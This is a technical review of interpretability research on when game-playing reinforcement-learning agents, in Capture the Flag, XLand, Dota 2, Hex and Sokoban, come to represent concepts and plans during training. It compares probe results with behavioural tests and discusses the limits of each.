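A linear probe can detect a concept whether the information is spread across many neurons or concentrated in one, because it can combine many weak signals or rely on a single strong one. So the probe dates the concept to 45,000 games or earlier, and the later reorganisation into one neuron may not change its score much. The reorganisation also doesn't establish that the agent uses the information more than before. The researchers did not silence the neuron to see whether the agent would treat its teammate differently.

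### What the agents were doing meanwhile

To track behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for, the team cut recorded games into two-second clips. Each clip had 30 steps, with 56 yes-or-no facts per step, such as which room the agent was in and whether it could see its teammate. A neural network compressed each clip to 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 32 groups. The researchers then watched the clips and named the groups they recognised.

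Three of these behaviours rose and fell at different times. Waiting in the opponent's base for the flag to reappear ("opponent base camping") appeared early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway through, then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more frequent again towards the end, as the agents' internal penalty for captures by the opposing team grew.

| Training games | Knowledge in the agent's internal state | Behaviour and playing strength |
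|---|---|---|
| Early | Own base, then the opponent's base and flag pickup | Opponent base camping appears |
| About 45,000 | Many neurons jointly encode "my teammate has the flag" | |
| About 100,000 | | The agents overtake average human players |
| About 180,000 to 200,000 | A single neuron encodes "my teammate has the flag" | The agents overtake strong human players, and their mix of behaviours is closest to the human one |
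| Up to 450,000 | | Teammate following has mostly gone, and home defence is more common |

Jaderberg and colleagues measured how often human players and agents showed each of the 32 behaviours. The agents most resembled human players at 200,000 games, and after that they became stronger and less like people. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the agents came to follow teammates less because they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way.

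### Two timelines, but no race between them

The table gives only limited evidence that a concept comes before the related behaviour, because no concept and behaviour in it match exactly. The closest pair is the concept "my teammate has the flag", which was decodable at 45,000 games, and the behaviour of following a teammate, which peaked later.

The researchers counted how often agents followed a teammate, which is a poor measure of whether they could. An agent might be able to follow a flag carrier long before doing so helps it win. By the end of training, agents almost never followed a teammate, but that is no reason to think they had lost the ability, and the finished agent still had its teammate-flag neuron. Calculating a lead time would require a behavioural test that puts the agent in situations where following the carrier is clearly the best choice and records the first checkpoint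 at which it does so.

Knowledge and behaviour also share causes. When the reward for tagging rises, agents tag more, see more tagging and benefit more from representing it. Behaviour can also come first and provide the experience needed to learn a concept, since an agent that never leaves its base will rarely encounter a stray flag. The study shows knowledge and behaviour developing in parallel, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

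Checkpoints are also harder to compare in Capture the Flag than in chess. McGrath and colleagues could show every version of AlphaZero the same chess positions, but a Capture the Flag agent's internal state depends on what it has seen so far in the game, and a weak agent sees different things from a strong one. If the team probed each checkpoint on its own games, part of any change in score may come from differences between the games. The 30 agents in the population also copied each other's parameters, so they don't provide 30 independent observations of the order of learning.

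### XLand: a map of the finished agent

DeepMind's XLand is a three-dimensional environment that generates both the landscape and the rules. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 different XLand games. The agent receives its goal as a logical formula, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent". It earns a reward of 1 at every moment the formula is true.

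The network has a recurrent part that processes what the agent sees and a part that encodes the goal. A goal-attention module (GOAT) combines the two before the agent chooses an action. Stooke and colleagues recorded the outputs of all three parts. According to the appendix of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, they used 180,000 moments from 3,000 episodes, but the main text gives the number of episodes as 30,000.

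The team used Kohonen networks, also called self-organising maps, instead of linear probes. Each map is separate from the agent and has 900 units arranged in a disc. Each unit stores a typical pattern of the agent's activations. For every recorded pattern, the training algorithm finds the unit with the most similar stored pattern, then adjusts the patterns stored by that unit and its neighbours to be slightly closer to the recorded one. Eventually, nearby units store similar patterns.

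This process uses no labels. Only afterwards did the team colour each unit by how often a property, such as "the agent is holding an object", was true of the moments assigned to it. They then predicted the property from the colour and measured balanced accuracy,

BAC = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

where TP and TN count the true cases and false cases that the prediction got right, and FN and FP count those that it got wrong. Guessing gives 50%. The team considered a property present in a module if the map reached 80%. They also looked for single units that could predict a property alone, and found four with a balanced accuracy above 75%:

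- "Early in the episode", which meant roughly the first half.
- "Optimistic", which meant that the agent's estimate of future reward was above a fixed level.
- "In a rewarding state", which meant that the goal formula was currently true.
- "Several conditions unmet", which meant that the agent was not being rewarded and that more than one condition had to change before it would be.

The team paid the most attention to the result for rewarding states, because the part of the network that selects actions never receives the reward. To detect success, it has to compare its observations with the formula. But training prepared it for this more directly than in Capture the Flag. One training loss taught the network to predict which conditions in its goal were true, using the correct answers from the simulator, and GOAT receives those predictions as an input. Working out whether the goal is satisfied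 from the predictions and the formula takes a small logical step.

"Optimistic" is even weaker evidence. It refers to the agent's own value estimate, and training keeps GOAT's value estimates close to the agent's, so the module's activations should carry this information. "Several conditions unmet" depends partly on the goal, since a goal with one condition can never have several unmet.

Some properties did not appear in the maps. None of the three modules passed the test for "knows entire state", and Stooke and colleagues concluded that the agent has a good but focused understanding, limited mainly to the option it is pursuing. However, they counted this property as true only when all of the network's predictions about the conditions were correct. A network could predict most conditions accurately without representing whether all its predictions were right, so the negative result doesn't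 show that the agent ignores the other options. A flat map made without labels can also miss information that a linear probe would find.

In one episode, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab happened to land against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and climbed it. As the pyramid came into view, the agent's value estimate rose quickly, and the activity on the map became similar to the pattern at the end of another successful task. The team calls this a "content" state, but the measurements show only that the two activation patterns are similar.

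Stooke and colleagues applied these maps only to their trained agent. They saved 13 checkpoints, 10 billion training steps apart, but used them to study behaviour. Every checkpoint played every other in games such as hide and seek, and later checkpoints hid and sought better. In another game, later checkpoints were more likely to choose an object the other player did not need, though this did not raise their average score. Mapping the same 13 networks might have shown whether a representation of the other player's aims developed as this choice became more common. Even then, the earliest learning would have been hard to see, because these agents partly imitated the previous generation for their first 4 billion steps.

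### OpenAI Five: forecasts from a recurrent state

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Each of its five players received about 16,000 numbers describing the situation, rather than pixels, and had a recurrent network with its own internal state. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner and colleagues (2019) trained small additional networks to predict from that state which team would win, how a character's wealth would eventually rank within its team, and which enemy buildings the character would soon help to destroy.

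The training system processed games in segments of about 30 seconds, so the answer usually lay outside the segment. To train the predictor of the final result, the team used the true outcome as the label in the last segment. In each earlier segment, they used the predictor's own estimate at the end of that segment. Over many games, information about the result spread back to the earlier segments.

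Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give the corresponding rule for events such as the fall of a tower:

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is therefore 1 just before the event and smaller the further away the event is. A step lasts about 0.13 seconds, so the label for a tower that will fall in one minute, about 450 steps away, is about 0.61.

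The ability to tell who is winning came early. Berner and colleagues replayed the first game against OG through successive versions of a second agent, trained from scratch. Version 5,000 still played badly but already had some sense of which situations lead to victory. The forecasts of later versions came closer and closer to those of the original OpenAI Five, although the two agents had trained separately. Every version received the same game, so the differences between their forecasts were not caused by different examples. Berner and colleagues note that human spectators with little experience can also estimate who is ahead.

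This early success is not quite a probing result, because the win predictor passed a small training signal back into the agent, which encouraged the network to carry the information. The predictors for wealth and buildings passed back no such signal, so they are closer to ordinary probes, although their hidden layers make them more powerful than linear probes.

Raiman and colleagues used these building predictors to test successive versions of the agent on 1,000 self-play games. They measured how well the predictors anticipated which buildings the agent's team would destroy and which it would lose. Predictions about the team's own attacks were at their best after 10,000 versions, while those about enemy attacks were still improving at version 56,000. One would expect this order if an agent's internal state reflects its own course of action sooner than its opponents', especially since much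 of the opponents' activity is hidden from view.

As training went on, the first correct prediction also came further ahead of the event. Raiman and colleagues describe this as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, a much longer horizon than the 1.3 seconds of the Capture the Flag probes. In one case, the predicted probability that two characters would destroy a tower rose as they attacked it, then fell to zero after human opponents chased them off.

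Either a plan or a good forecast would produce this pattern. The same method also predicts a character's death, and in one scene the predicted probability of death rose while the character was fleeing, which is not evidence that the agent planned to die. To separate plans from forecasts, a researcher would at least need to know how well a predictor does from the observations alone. Raiman and colleagues reported no such baseline, but Bush and colleagues later included one in their study of Sokoban.

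### Simpler worlds and the limits of linear probes

Some recent studies have returned to small two-dimensional worlds, where researchers know exactly what a good representation should contain. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), researchers used linear probes to predict an agent's position in a two-room environment from the activations of a learned model of that environment. For two versions of the model, the predictions correlated with the true position at above 0.997, so a weighted sum of the activations gave the position almost perfectly.

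*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a very different result for a language model moving through grid worlds. Linear probes reconstructed maps from the model's activations with only 39.1% accuracy. Probes with hidden layers did better, but their maps were still coarse. They often marked several cells around the true location as the agent or the goal, and they located both less accurately in larger grids.

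The contrast affects how to interpret the Capture the Flag timeline, which is based entirely on linear probes. Knowledge about teammates may appear late in the timeline because the agents acquired it late, or because they first encoded it in a nonlinear form that logistic regression could not detect.

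## Which comes first in Hex, using a concept or representing it?

In Hex, the agent used concepts before it represented them. Lovering and colleagues found that their agent began to improve on behavioural tests for concepts such as the bridge before linear probes on its network did. They suggest that the tree search first finds a winning reply, and training then teaches the network to propose that reply itself. The chess and Capture the Flag studies could not have established which came first, because neither had behavioural tests for individual concepts.

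### The game and the agent

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by joining the top and bottom edges with a chain of stones, and White by joining the left and right edges. Players never capture stones, and a game cannot end in a draw. With perfect play, whoever moves first wins.

A virtual connection is a link between stones that the opponent cannot break even by moving first. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones can be joined through either of two empty cells.

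Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero-style agents for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which studied how playing strength depends on computing power and board size. Lovering and colleagues used the strongest of these agents for the 9×9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search builds a tree of only 64 positions per move. A perfect player would win every game when moving first. This agent won 92% of the games in which it moved first against MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

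The network is fully connected, so it receives the board as a flat list of cells and has to learn from playing which cells are neighbours.

### Nine concepts, tested in two ways

Lovering and colleagues took nine concepts from guides for human players.

| Family | Concepts | Use to a player |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | Stones that the owner can join whatever the opponent does |
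| Edge | Edge template | A stone that can reach the edge whatever the opponent does |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | Whether a forced run of moves along the edge favours the defender or the attacker |
| Negative | Dead cells, captured cells | Cells that are not worth filling |

A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever colour fills it. A cell is captured if one player can always make it dead by answering the opponent's move there.

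Of the 2,500 boards per concept, the team used about 2,000 to fit the probes and 500 to test them. They placed each concept's pattern at different locations on an empty board and added random enemy stones. The comparison boards had the same numbers of stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered at random. The team measured selectivity against boards with scrambled cells. This control suits a fully connected network well because such a network treats all cells alike before training. A probe on the untrained network should therefore do equally well on real and scrambled boards, so any consistent difference has to come from training.

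The behavioural tests use 100 constructed positions per concept. Each position for the bridge concept has a bridge on the board, both players' stones connected to their edges, and the fewest extra stones needed to make the position legal. White then fills one of the bridge's cells, and only the reply that completes the bridge wins.

The positions had to be this strict because the agent's training rewards winning regardless of the number of moves, so it has no reason to win quickly. When Lovering and colleagues left out White's connection to the edges, the agent passed the test less often because it could take a longer route and still be sure of winning.

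The agent should avoid filling dead and captured cells, but no particular move is correct, so the team let it play the game out against itself and counted a failure if it ever filled one.

### Play improved before the probes did

Behavioural test results first rose 5% above the baseline about halfway through training, and probe accuracy did so later. Both levelled off only near the end of training. The team saw stronger signs of discovery by search for the internal concepts than for any others.

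The two ladder concepts are an exception. Probes detected them easily, perhaps because ladders run along the edges of the board, where fewer arrangements are possible. But the probes had low selectivity for these concepts, so their success is weak evidence of what the network had learned.

The team measured "halfway" in checkpoints, and Jones had saved 21 of them at exponentially increasing amounts of computation. If each checkpoint had taken 1.5 times as much computation as the one before (an invented figure), the agent would have reached the halfway checkpoint after less than 2% of its total training. A lead of one checkpoint would also mean far more training late in the run than early on.

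The agent's test results improved first when it used its tree search. The network's policy alone began to prefer the right reply later. The team judged that the agent gained a usable grasp of the bridge about 60% of the way through training.

So the negative lead time compares probes of the network alone with play aided by search. Comparing the probes with the policy alone would be fairer. The network computes its policy from the activations of its last layer, so once the policy reliably picks the right reply, those activations must contain enough information to locate it. A probe could still lag behind the policy, because the policy has to rank the cells of one board, while the probe has to detect a bridge anywhere on any board with a single set of weights.

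### How a discovery by the search gets into the network

This example of the proposed mechanism uses invented numbers. White has just filled one cell of Black's bridge, and Black must fill the other, cell B. The network's policy gives B a probability of 2%, about the same as random guessing.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, give the standard AlphaZero rule for choosing which move to try next. The search picks the move a with the highest score

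Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of trying the move so far, p(a) is its probability under the policy, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a constant.

Let c be 1, and let untried moves start with a Q of 0. After 25 tries, the network's top-rated move has a policy probability of 30%, ten tries and an average result of −0.2, because the search has started to find White's winning answer to it. Its score is −0.2 + 0.3 × 5/11, or about −0.06. B is still untried and scores 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. If no other move scores higher, the search tries B. B completes the chain and wins the game under the rules, so Q(B) becomes 1. B then outscores every other move and gets the last 39 of the 64 tries, or 61%. The search has found the reply without any knowledge of bridges.

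The tries then become a training target. In the form given by *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the target probability of a move is

π(a) = n(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b n(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all moves b, and a lower temperature τ concentrates the target on the most-tried move. With τ = 1, the target for B is simply 61%. Under AlphaZero's loss, the upward pull on the network's raw score for B is proportional to the target minus the current probability, which here is 0.61 − 0.02 = 0.59.

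A single update changes the policy only slightly, but self-play produces bridges all over the board, and the search makes a similar correction for each one that matters. The network can reduce its loss on all of them at once by computing something about the pattern itself. A probe presumably starts to find the bridge in the activations when the network begins to do this.

A better policy also makes the next search more efficient. Once B's probability has risen to 20%, the search tries B almost immediately and can use nearly all of its 64 tries on it. The target for B then exceeds 90%, which raises the policy's probability further.

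Jones's agent used a variant of this search, adapted from Grill and colleagues. They calculate the improved policy directly from the estimated values of the moves:

π̄(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

Here λ shrinks as the number of tries grows, and α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If λ is 0.08, and B has a value of 1 while all other moves have a value of 0, then B gets about 92% of the probability. A newly found win therefore affects the target at once, whereas raw counts take many more tries to reflect it.

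The search still has to try the move once, and Grill and colleagues point out that this may take a large search budget if the move is unlikely. That could explain why the Hex agent improved so late on tests that one move of look-ahead can solve. Its search covers only 64 positions, and the board may have sixty empty cells, so the search can easily miss B if the network guides it badly.

### Independent evidence for the mechanism

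*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) had already proposed this division of labour, also for 9×9 Hex. In its method, the search finds good plans and the network generalises them to other positions.

Anthony and colleagues also tested how much a network can learn from a search. They trained one to predict how a conventional tree search divided its 10,000 trial games per move among the possible moves. After several rounds of training data, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without searching itself. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. The researchers did not probe the network, so these results show that it learned to play well, but not which concepts it learned.

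Search can find bridges without a neural network to suggest them. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program for 13×13 Hex whose value estimate measures only how many steps a player is from connecting. In one of five runs, the program with search scored 11.5% against the same program without search when given 100 tries, and 25% when given 200. With 800 tries it scored 59%, and with 1,600 it scored 100%, because it searched far enough ahead to find virtual connections built from bridges. The Hex agent's behavioural tests are much easier, since the bridge is already on the board and the agent only has to complete it.

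*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents attention maps from a network for 19×19 Hex, which show the cells that the network weights most heavily. One map highlights the stones that Black needs for a winning connection and leaves out irrelevant ones, and another highlights virtual connections. These are chosen examples from a trained network. They support the view that Hex networks come to represent such connections, but they don't show when in training this happens.

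### Learning that the pass rates miss

The agent was improving before it passed more tests. Lovering and colleagues measured how often the search scored the right move more than one standard deviation above the average move. This proportion rose before the pass rates of either the search or the policy did. They call what the agent has learned by then "pre-conceptual" information.

A pass-or-fail test misses this progress because it counts the right move only when the agent ranks it first. If B's probability rises from 2% to 10% while another move has 30%, the agent still fails. A graded measure of behaviour would therefore have placed the start of learning even earlier relative to the probes.

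One candidate for this early information is the layout of the board, because a network can hardly recognise a bridge without knowing which cells are neighbours. The team looked for the layout in the network's first layer, which has a separate list of weights for each cell, by checking whether the most similar lists belonged to neighbouring cells. The match between similar weights and neighbouring cells began to improve about halfway through training, but only after the first improvements in the behavioural tests, and was nearly perfect by the 15th of 20 checkpoints.

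This order makes sense if the search came first. The search program applies the rules exactly, so it detects a completed chain whether or not the network has learned the layout.

Lovering and colleagues conclude that simple and complex concepts develop in parallel, without an obvious curriculum. Frequency may matter more than complexity. According to *Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero*, AlphaZero agents learn the most common positions first, starting with those from early in the game, even though these are the hardest to model.

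### Why the agent still fills dead cells

At the end of training, the agent still made useless moves in about a quarter of the tests for negative concepts. Probes also detected these concepts less well than the others. The agent may never have fully learned what a dead cell is, or it may have made useless moves because it had no preference for winning quickly.

In one position that Lovering and colleagues analysed by hand, Black could win at once or play a move that guaranteed a win a turn later. They ran the search 100 times, and in most runs it gave the slower move a higher probability. Both moves had estimated values close to 1, so the search had almost no basis for choosing between them. In another won position, 49 of 100 continuations took more moves than necessary. MoHex avoids such delays because its programmers coded it to finish the connection.

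An agent can fill a dead cell in a won game and still win. Unlike the forced tests for the bridge, the negative tests therefore measure what the agent tends to do rather than what it can do. To test whether it can recognise dead cells, the team would have needed positions where wasting a move loses the game.

### Where the concepts are in the network

The team also made two versions of several concepts. In the short-term version, the pattern connects to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone and might help later. Probes detected short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. The same was true in networks with two and four layers.

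Lovering and colleagues offer two possible reasons why short-term concepts are easier to decode in later layers. Recognising one takes information from the whole board, since the chains have to reach the edges, and this may require more layers. Short-term concepts also bear directly on the next move, which the network computes at the end. The chess results look similar, with material easier to decode in earlier layers and threats of immediate checkmate in later ones. Probing only one layer could give the wrong date for when the network acquired a concept, so the team used the layer with the highest accuracy.

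### How firm is the order?

The probes and the behavioural tests used different artificial boards. A probe board might contain a lone bridge among random enemy stones, which would rarely occur in a real game. A test board has two nearly complete chains, which is closer to how real games end. If the network learns common positions first, the probes may have improved later than the test results partly because their boards were less like real games. Probing the network's activations on the test boards would remove this difference.

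In each test for a positive concept, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, and the team acknowledges that an agent could pass just by learning to interrupt such chains. Pass rates differed between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern matters too, but the differences were small.

The 5% criterion adds further uncertainty because it applies the same threshold to two scores with different chance levels. An agent that picks moves at random almost never passes a forced test, while a probe that guesses is right half the time. Equal rises in the two scores therefore need not reflect equal amounts of learning, and another threshold could change whether use or representation appears to come first.

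The main results also come from a single trained agent. The team repeated the measurements with three random seeds and made the same plots for three other agents with different network sizes, but did not retrain the main agent from a new starting point.

The study did not check whether the agent failed on the same boards where the probe missed the concept, or change the network's activations to see whether the agent's move changed. It therefore shows when the probes could find each concept, but not when the network's choice of move began to depend on it.

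## When does planning appear inside a Sokoban agent?

The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied developed most of its plan-like representations in the first fifth of its training. In the same period, it began to solve more puzzles when given extra computing time. The team measured both at 50 checkpoints and reported how closely they were related, but did not report when each began, so it remains unclear which came first.

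### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The boards in this study are eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns a point for pushing a box onto a target, loses a point for pushing one off, and earns ten more when all four are in place. It loses a hundredth of a point with each step.

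The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is "model-free", meaning it has no explicit model of the game. It was not given the rules, which AlphaZero's search relies on, or trained to predict the next board. Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents nevertheless solve more puzzles if they are made to stand still for a few steps before their first move. That looks like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

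The network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. In one round of computation, called a tick, each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its eight neighbours, plus a summary of the whole board. The agent runs three ticks before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next. After 250 million steps of play, it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

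### Two concepts about the future

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts at each square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

Suppose a row contains, from left to right, the agent, a box, an empty square and a target. The agent pushes the box right twice and the level ends. At the start, the box push direction is "right" for the box's square and the empty square, and "never" everywhere else. After the first push, the label of the box's original square changes to "never", because no box will leave it again.

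Unlike the chess concepts, these labels depend on the agent as well as the position, since the same board would have different labels for two agents that prefer different routes. A probe can predict them well only if its input contains information about what this particular agent will do.

The team fitted the probes on about 107,000 positions and tested them on about 26,000 from other levels. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question. With five possible answers, that makes 160 weights, far too few to work out a Sokoban solution. Larger probes used a patch of three by three squares. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for the five answers gives these macro F1 values:

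| Concept | Area the probe covers | Raw board | Agent's activations, range over the three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.23 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Agent approach direction | Three by three squares | 0.46 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Box push direction | One square | 0.25 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Box push direction | Three by three squares | 0.52 | 0.94–0.95 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because it sees only the content of a single square, such as "wall" or "box". Even the larger baseline covers only the immediate surroundings, while the activations at a square can depend on the entire board. So the gap between the probe and the baselines shows that the network has gathered relevant information at each square, but not how much computation that took. The larger patch helps the baseline far more than it helps the probe on the activations, which suggests that the network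 stores its predictions about a square at the corresponding position in its grid of activations.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained probes with 10,240 weights on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan more as directions attached to squares of the board than as a sequence of moves.

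### How the plan develops before the first move

To see whether the agent works on its plan, the team made it stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks for both concepts. The board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the network's own computation.

The team drew the decoded arrows on the board after each tick. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and joined in the middle. Sometimes two routes led to the same target, and one later switched to a different target. When the researchers took the agent off the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not others. These are chosen examples from hand-made levels, so they show what the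 network can do but not how often it does it.

In a further experiment, the researchers built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed to stand still for three steps to do the same when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with the plan spreading back from the far end a few squares at a time.

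### Changing the plan to change the route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They added the probe's weights **w** for one answer to the activations **g** at a chosen square:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**

Adding the weights for "never" should make the network treat the square as one that the agent will not enter, or that no box will leave.

They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added "never" to the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

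| Edited layer | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path, so some sets of random weights must have diverted the agent in most levels. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the short route in any way. In addition, the 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

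Another experiment is less open to this objection because it improved the agent's play, which random damage is unlikely to do. The team built 200 blocked-corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. Adding the right directions to its plan let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

Edits have a weaker effect in ordinary difficult levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and edited single squares of its plan in the hardest levels of a standard collection. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82%. The corresponding figures for changing the agent's own planned direction were 7% and 21%.

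Differences between the levels probably explain much of this. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which both routes worked, whereas in a hard level most alternative pushes are mistakes. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their edits tended to fail when the new push would have left a box stuck.

### The first 50 million steps of training

Bush and colleagues saved the agent after every million steps of play, up to 50 million. At each checkpoint they trained new one-square probes and recorded their macro F1. They also measured planning in the agent's behaviour by giving it 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, which are harder than most of its training levels, and counting how many more it solved after standing still for five steps.

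Probe scores and gains from thinking time were strongly correlated across checkpoints. The team concludes that the agent benefits reliably from thinking time only once its representations of the two concepts are well enough formed. The correlation is also evidence against a long negative lead time like the one in Hex. If thinking time had helped well before the plans were decodable, some checkpoints would have had poor probe scores but large gains.

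The correlation is much weaker evidence that the plans cause the gains. Almost all of an agent's abilities improve early in training, so almost any two of them will be correlated over that period. All 50 checkpoints also come from one training run, and each differs little from the one before.

The appendices add a more specific measure, the rise in the probe's macro F1 between the first and last of the 15 extra ticks at each checkpoint. This indicates how much the agent improves its plan while it stands still. This ability also appeared early in training, and the checkpoints that had it were the ones that solved more levels with extra time. That is better evidence of a connection because it links the additional levels solved to changes in the plan during the pause.

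So do the plans, the ability to refine them and the benefit from thinking time arrive together or one after another? Bush and colleagues describe them as arriving at similar points in training and give no starting date for any of them. Three features of the measurements would make such dates hard to interpret:

- The plan has to be at least partly decodable before anyone can measure its refinement, because refinement is a difference between two probe scores. The method makes it almost impossible for refinement to come first.
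- The labels depend on the agent's behaviour, which is why each checkpoint needed its own probes and its own games. A beginner that moves erratically has a future that no probe could predict well. Some of the rise in probe scores may reflect steadier play instead of better plans.
- An early agent might refine its plans and still fail every medium-difficulty level. Easier levels might have revealed a benefit from thinking time sooner.

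With a checkpoint every million steps, the team could have detected a lead of a few million if they had dated each development.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study supports the view that the behaviour appears early. They trained their agent for two billion steps and compared its success with eight steps of thinking time and with none. Most of the benefit from thinking time had appeared by 70 million training steps, 3.5% of the way through. The benefit grew a little until 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

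The agent improved at medium levels, where its success rate without extra time rose from 48% at 100 million steps to 77% at the end of training. The researchers suspect that it had become better at judging when to think. They found that it often walks in a small loop near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Making it stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early loops. The decoded plan also grew faster during loops, by 2.0 squares per step compared with 1.4 at other times. An agent that already takes time to think gains less from extra time imposed by researchers, so this behavioural measure can fall while planning improves.

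### The mechanism behind the plan

Probes can find a plan without revealing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of that process from the weights of a trained DRC network.

Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and each number belongs to a different channel, which is a grid covering the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that 59 hold parts of planned paths, so anyone who knows the channels can read the plan without a probe. In a "box right" channel, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two.

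To test this interpretation, the team stopped the path channels from carrying information from one move to the next, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

The plan starts as a few active squares next to boxes and targets. At every tick, small filters copy this activity one square further along the channel's direction, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker filters pass the activity to another channel, which adds a turn to the route. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path, erasing dead-end routes. If two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

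A route can grow by only a few squares per tick, so longer corridors require more thinking time. Knowing this, the researchers strengthened the filters by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer walls).

Whether this counts as search depends on how search is defined. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several complete plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later account fits that conclusion fairly well, because it describes competition between fragments of routes rather than complete plans. The network does not appear to store a route's length, and shorter routes tend to win because they connect first. The 2025 team still calls the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own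 internal reasoning. That label depends on interpreting the strength of the path activity as a learned estimate of value, and this interpretation is more debatable than the mechanism itself.

The mechanism also affects how to read the training timeline. Changing the path channels directly redirected the agent more reliably than the earlier probes had. It worked in 86% of cases for boxes and 53% for the agent's own path. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A rise in a probe's score during training could therefore come partly from those channels. The team found the same kinds of filters in four other trained networks but did not follow them through training. Measuring the filters at successive checkpoints would show more directly than probes can when the planning mechanism forms.

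### Is the architecture doing the work?

A DRC network seems well suited to Sokoban. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, its filters connect neighbouring squares, and its repeated ticks let the network extend a route before the agent has to move. One could object that planning appeared early because the designers had built in most of what it needs.

Bush and colleagues tried to separate these features by training a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per move, which makes it a fairly ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of new levels, and five steps of thinking time let it solve a further 5.3% of medium levels. Probes found both concepts, but only in some of the later layers. An agent with one layer and nine ticks also represented both concepts, though thinking time added just 0.8%.

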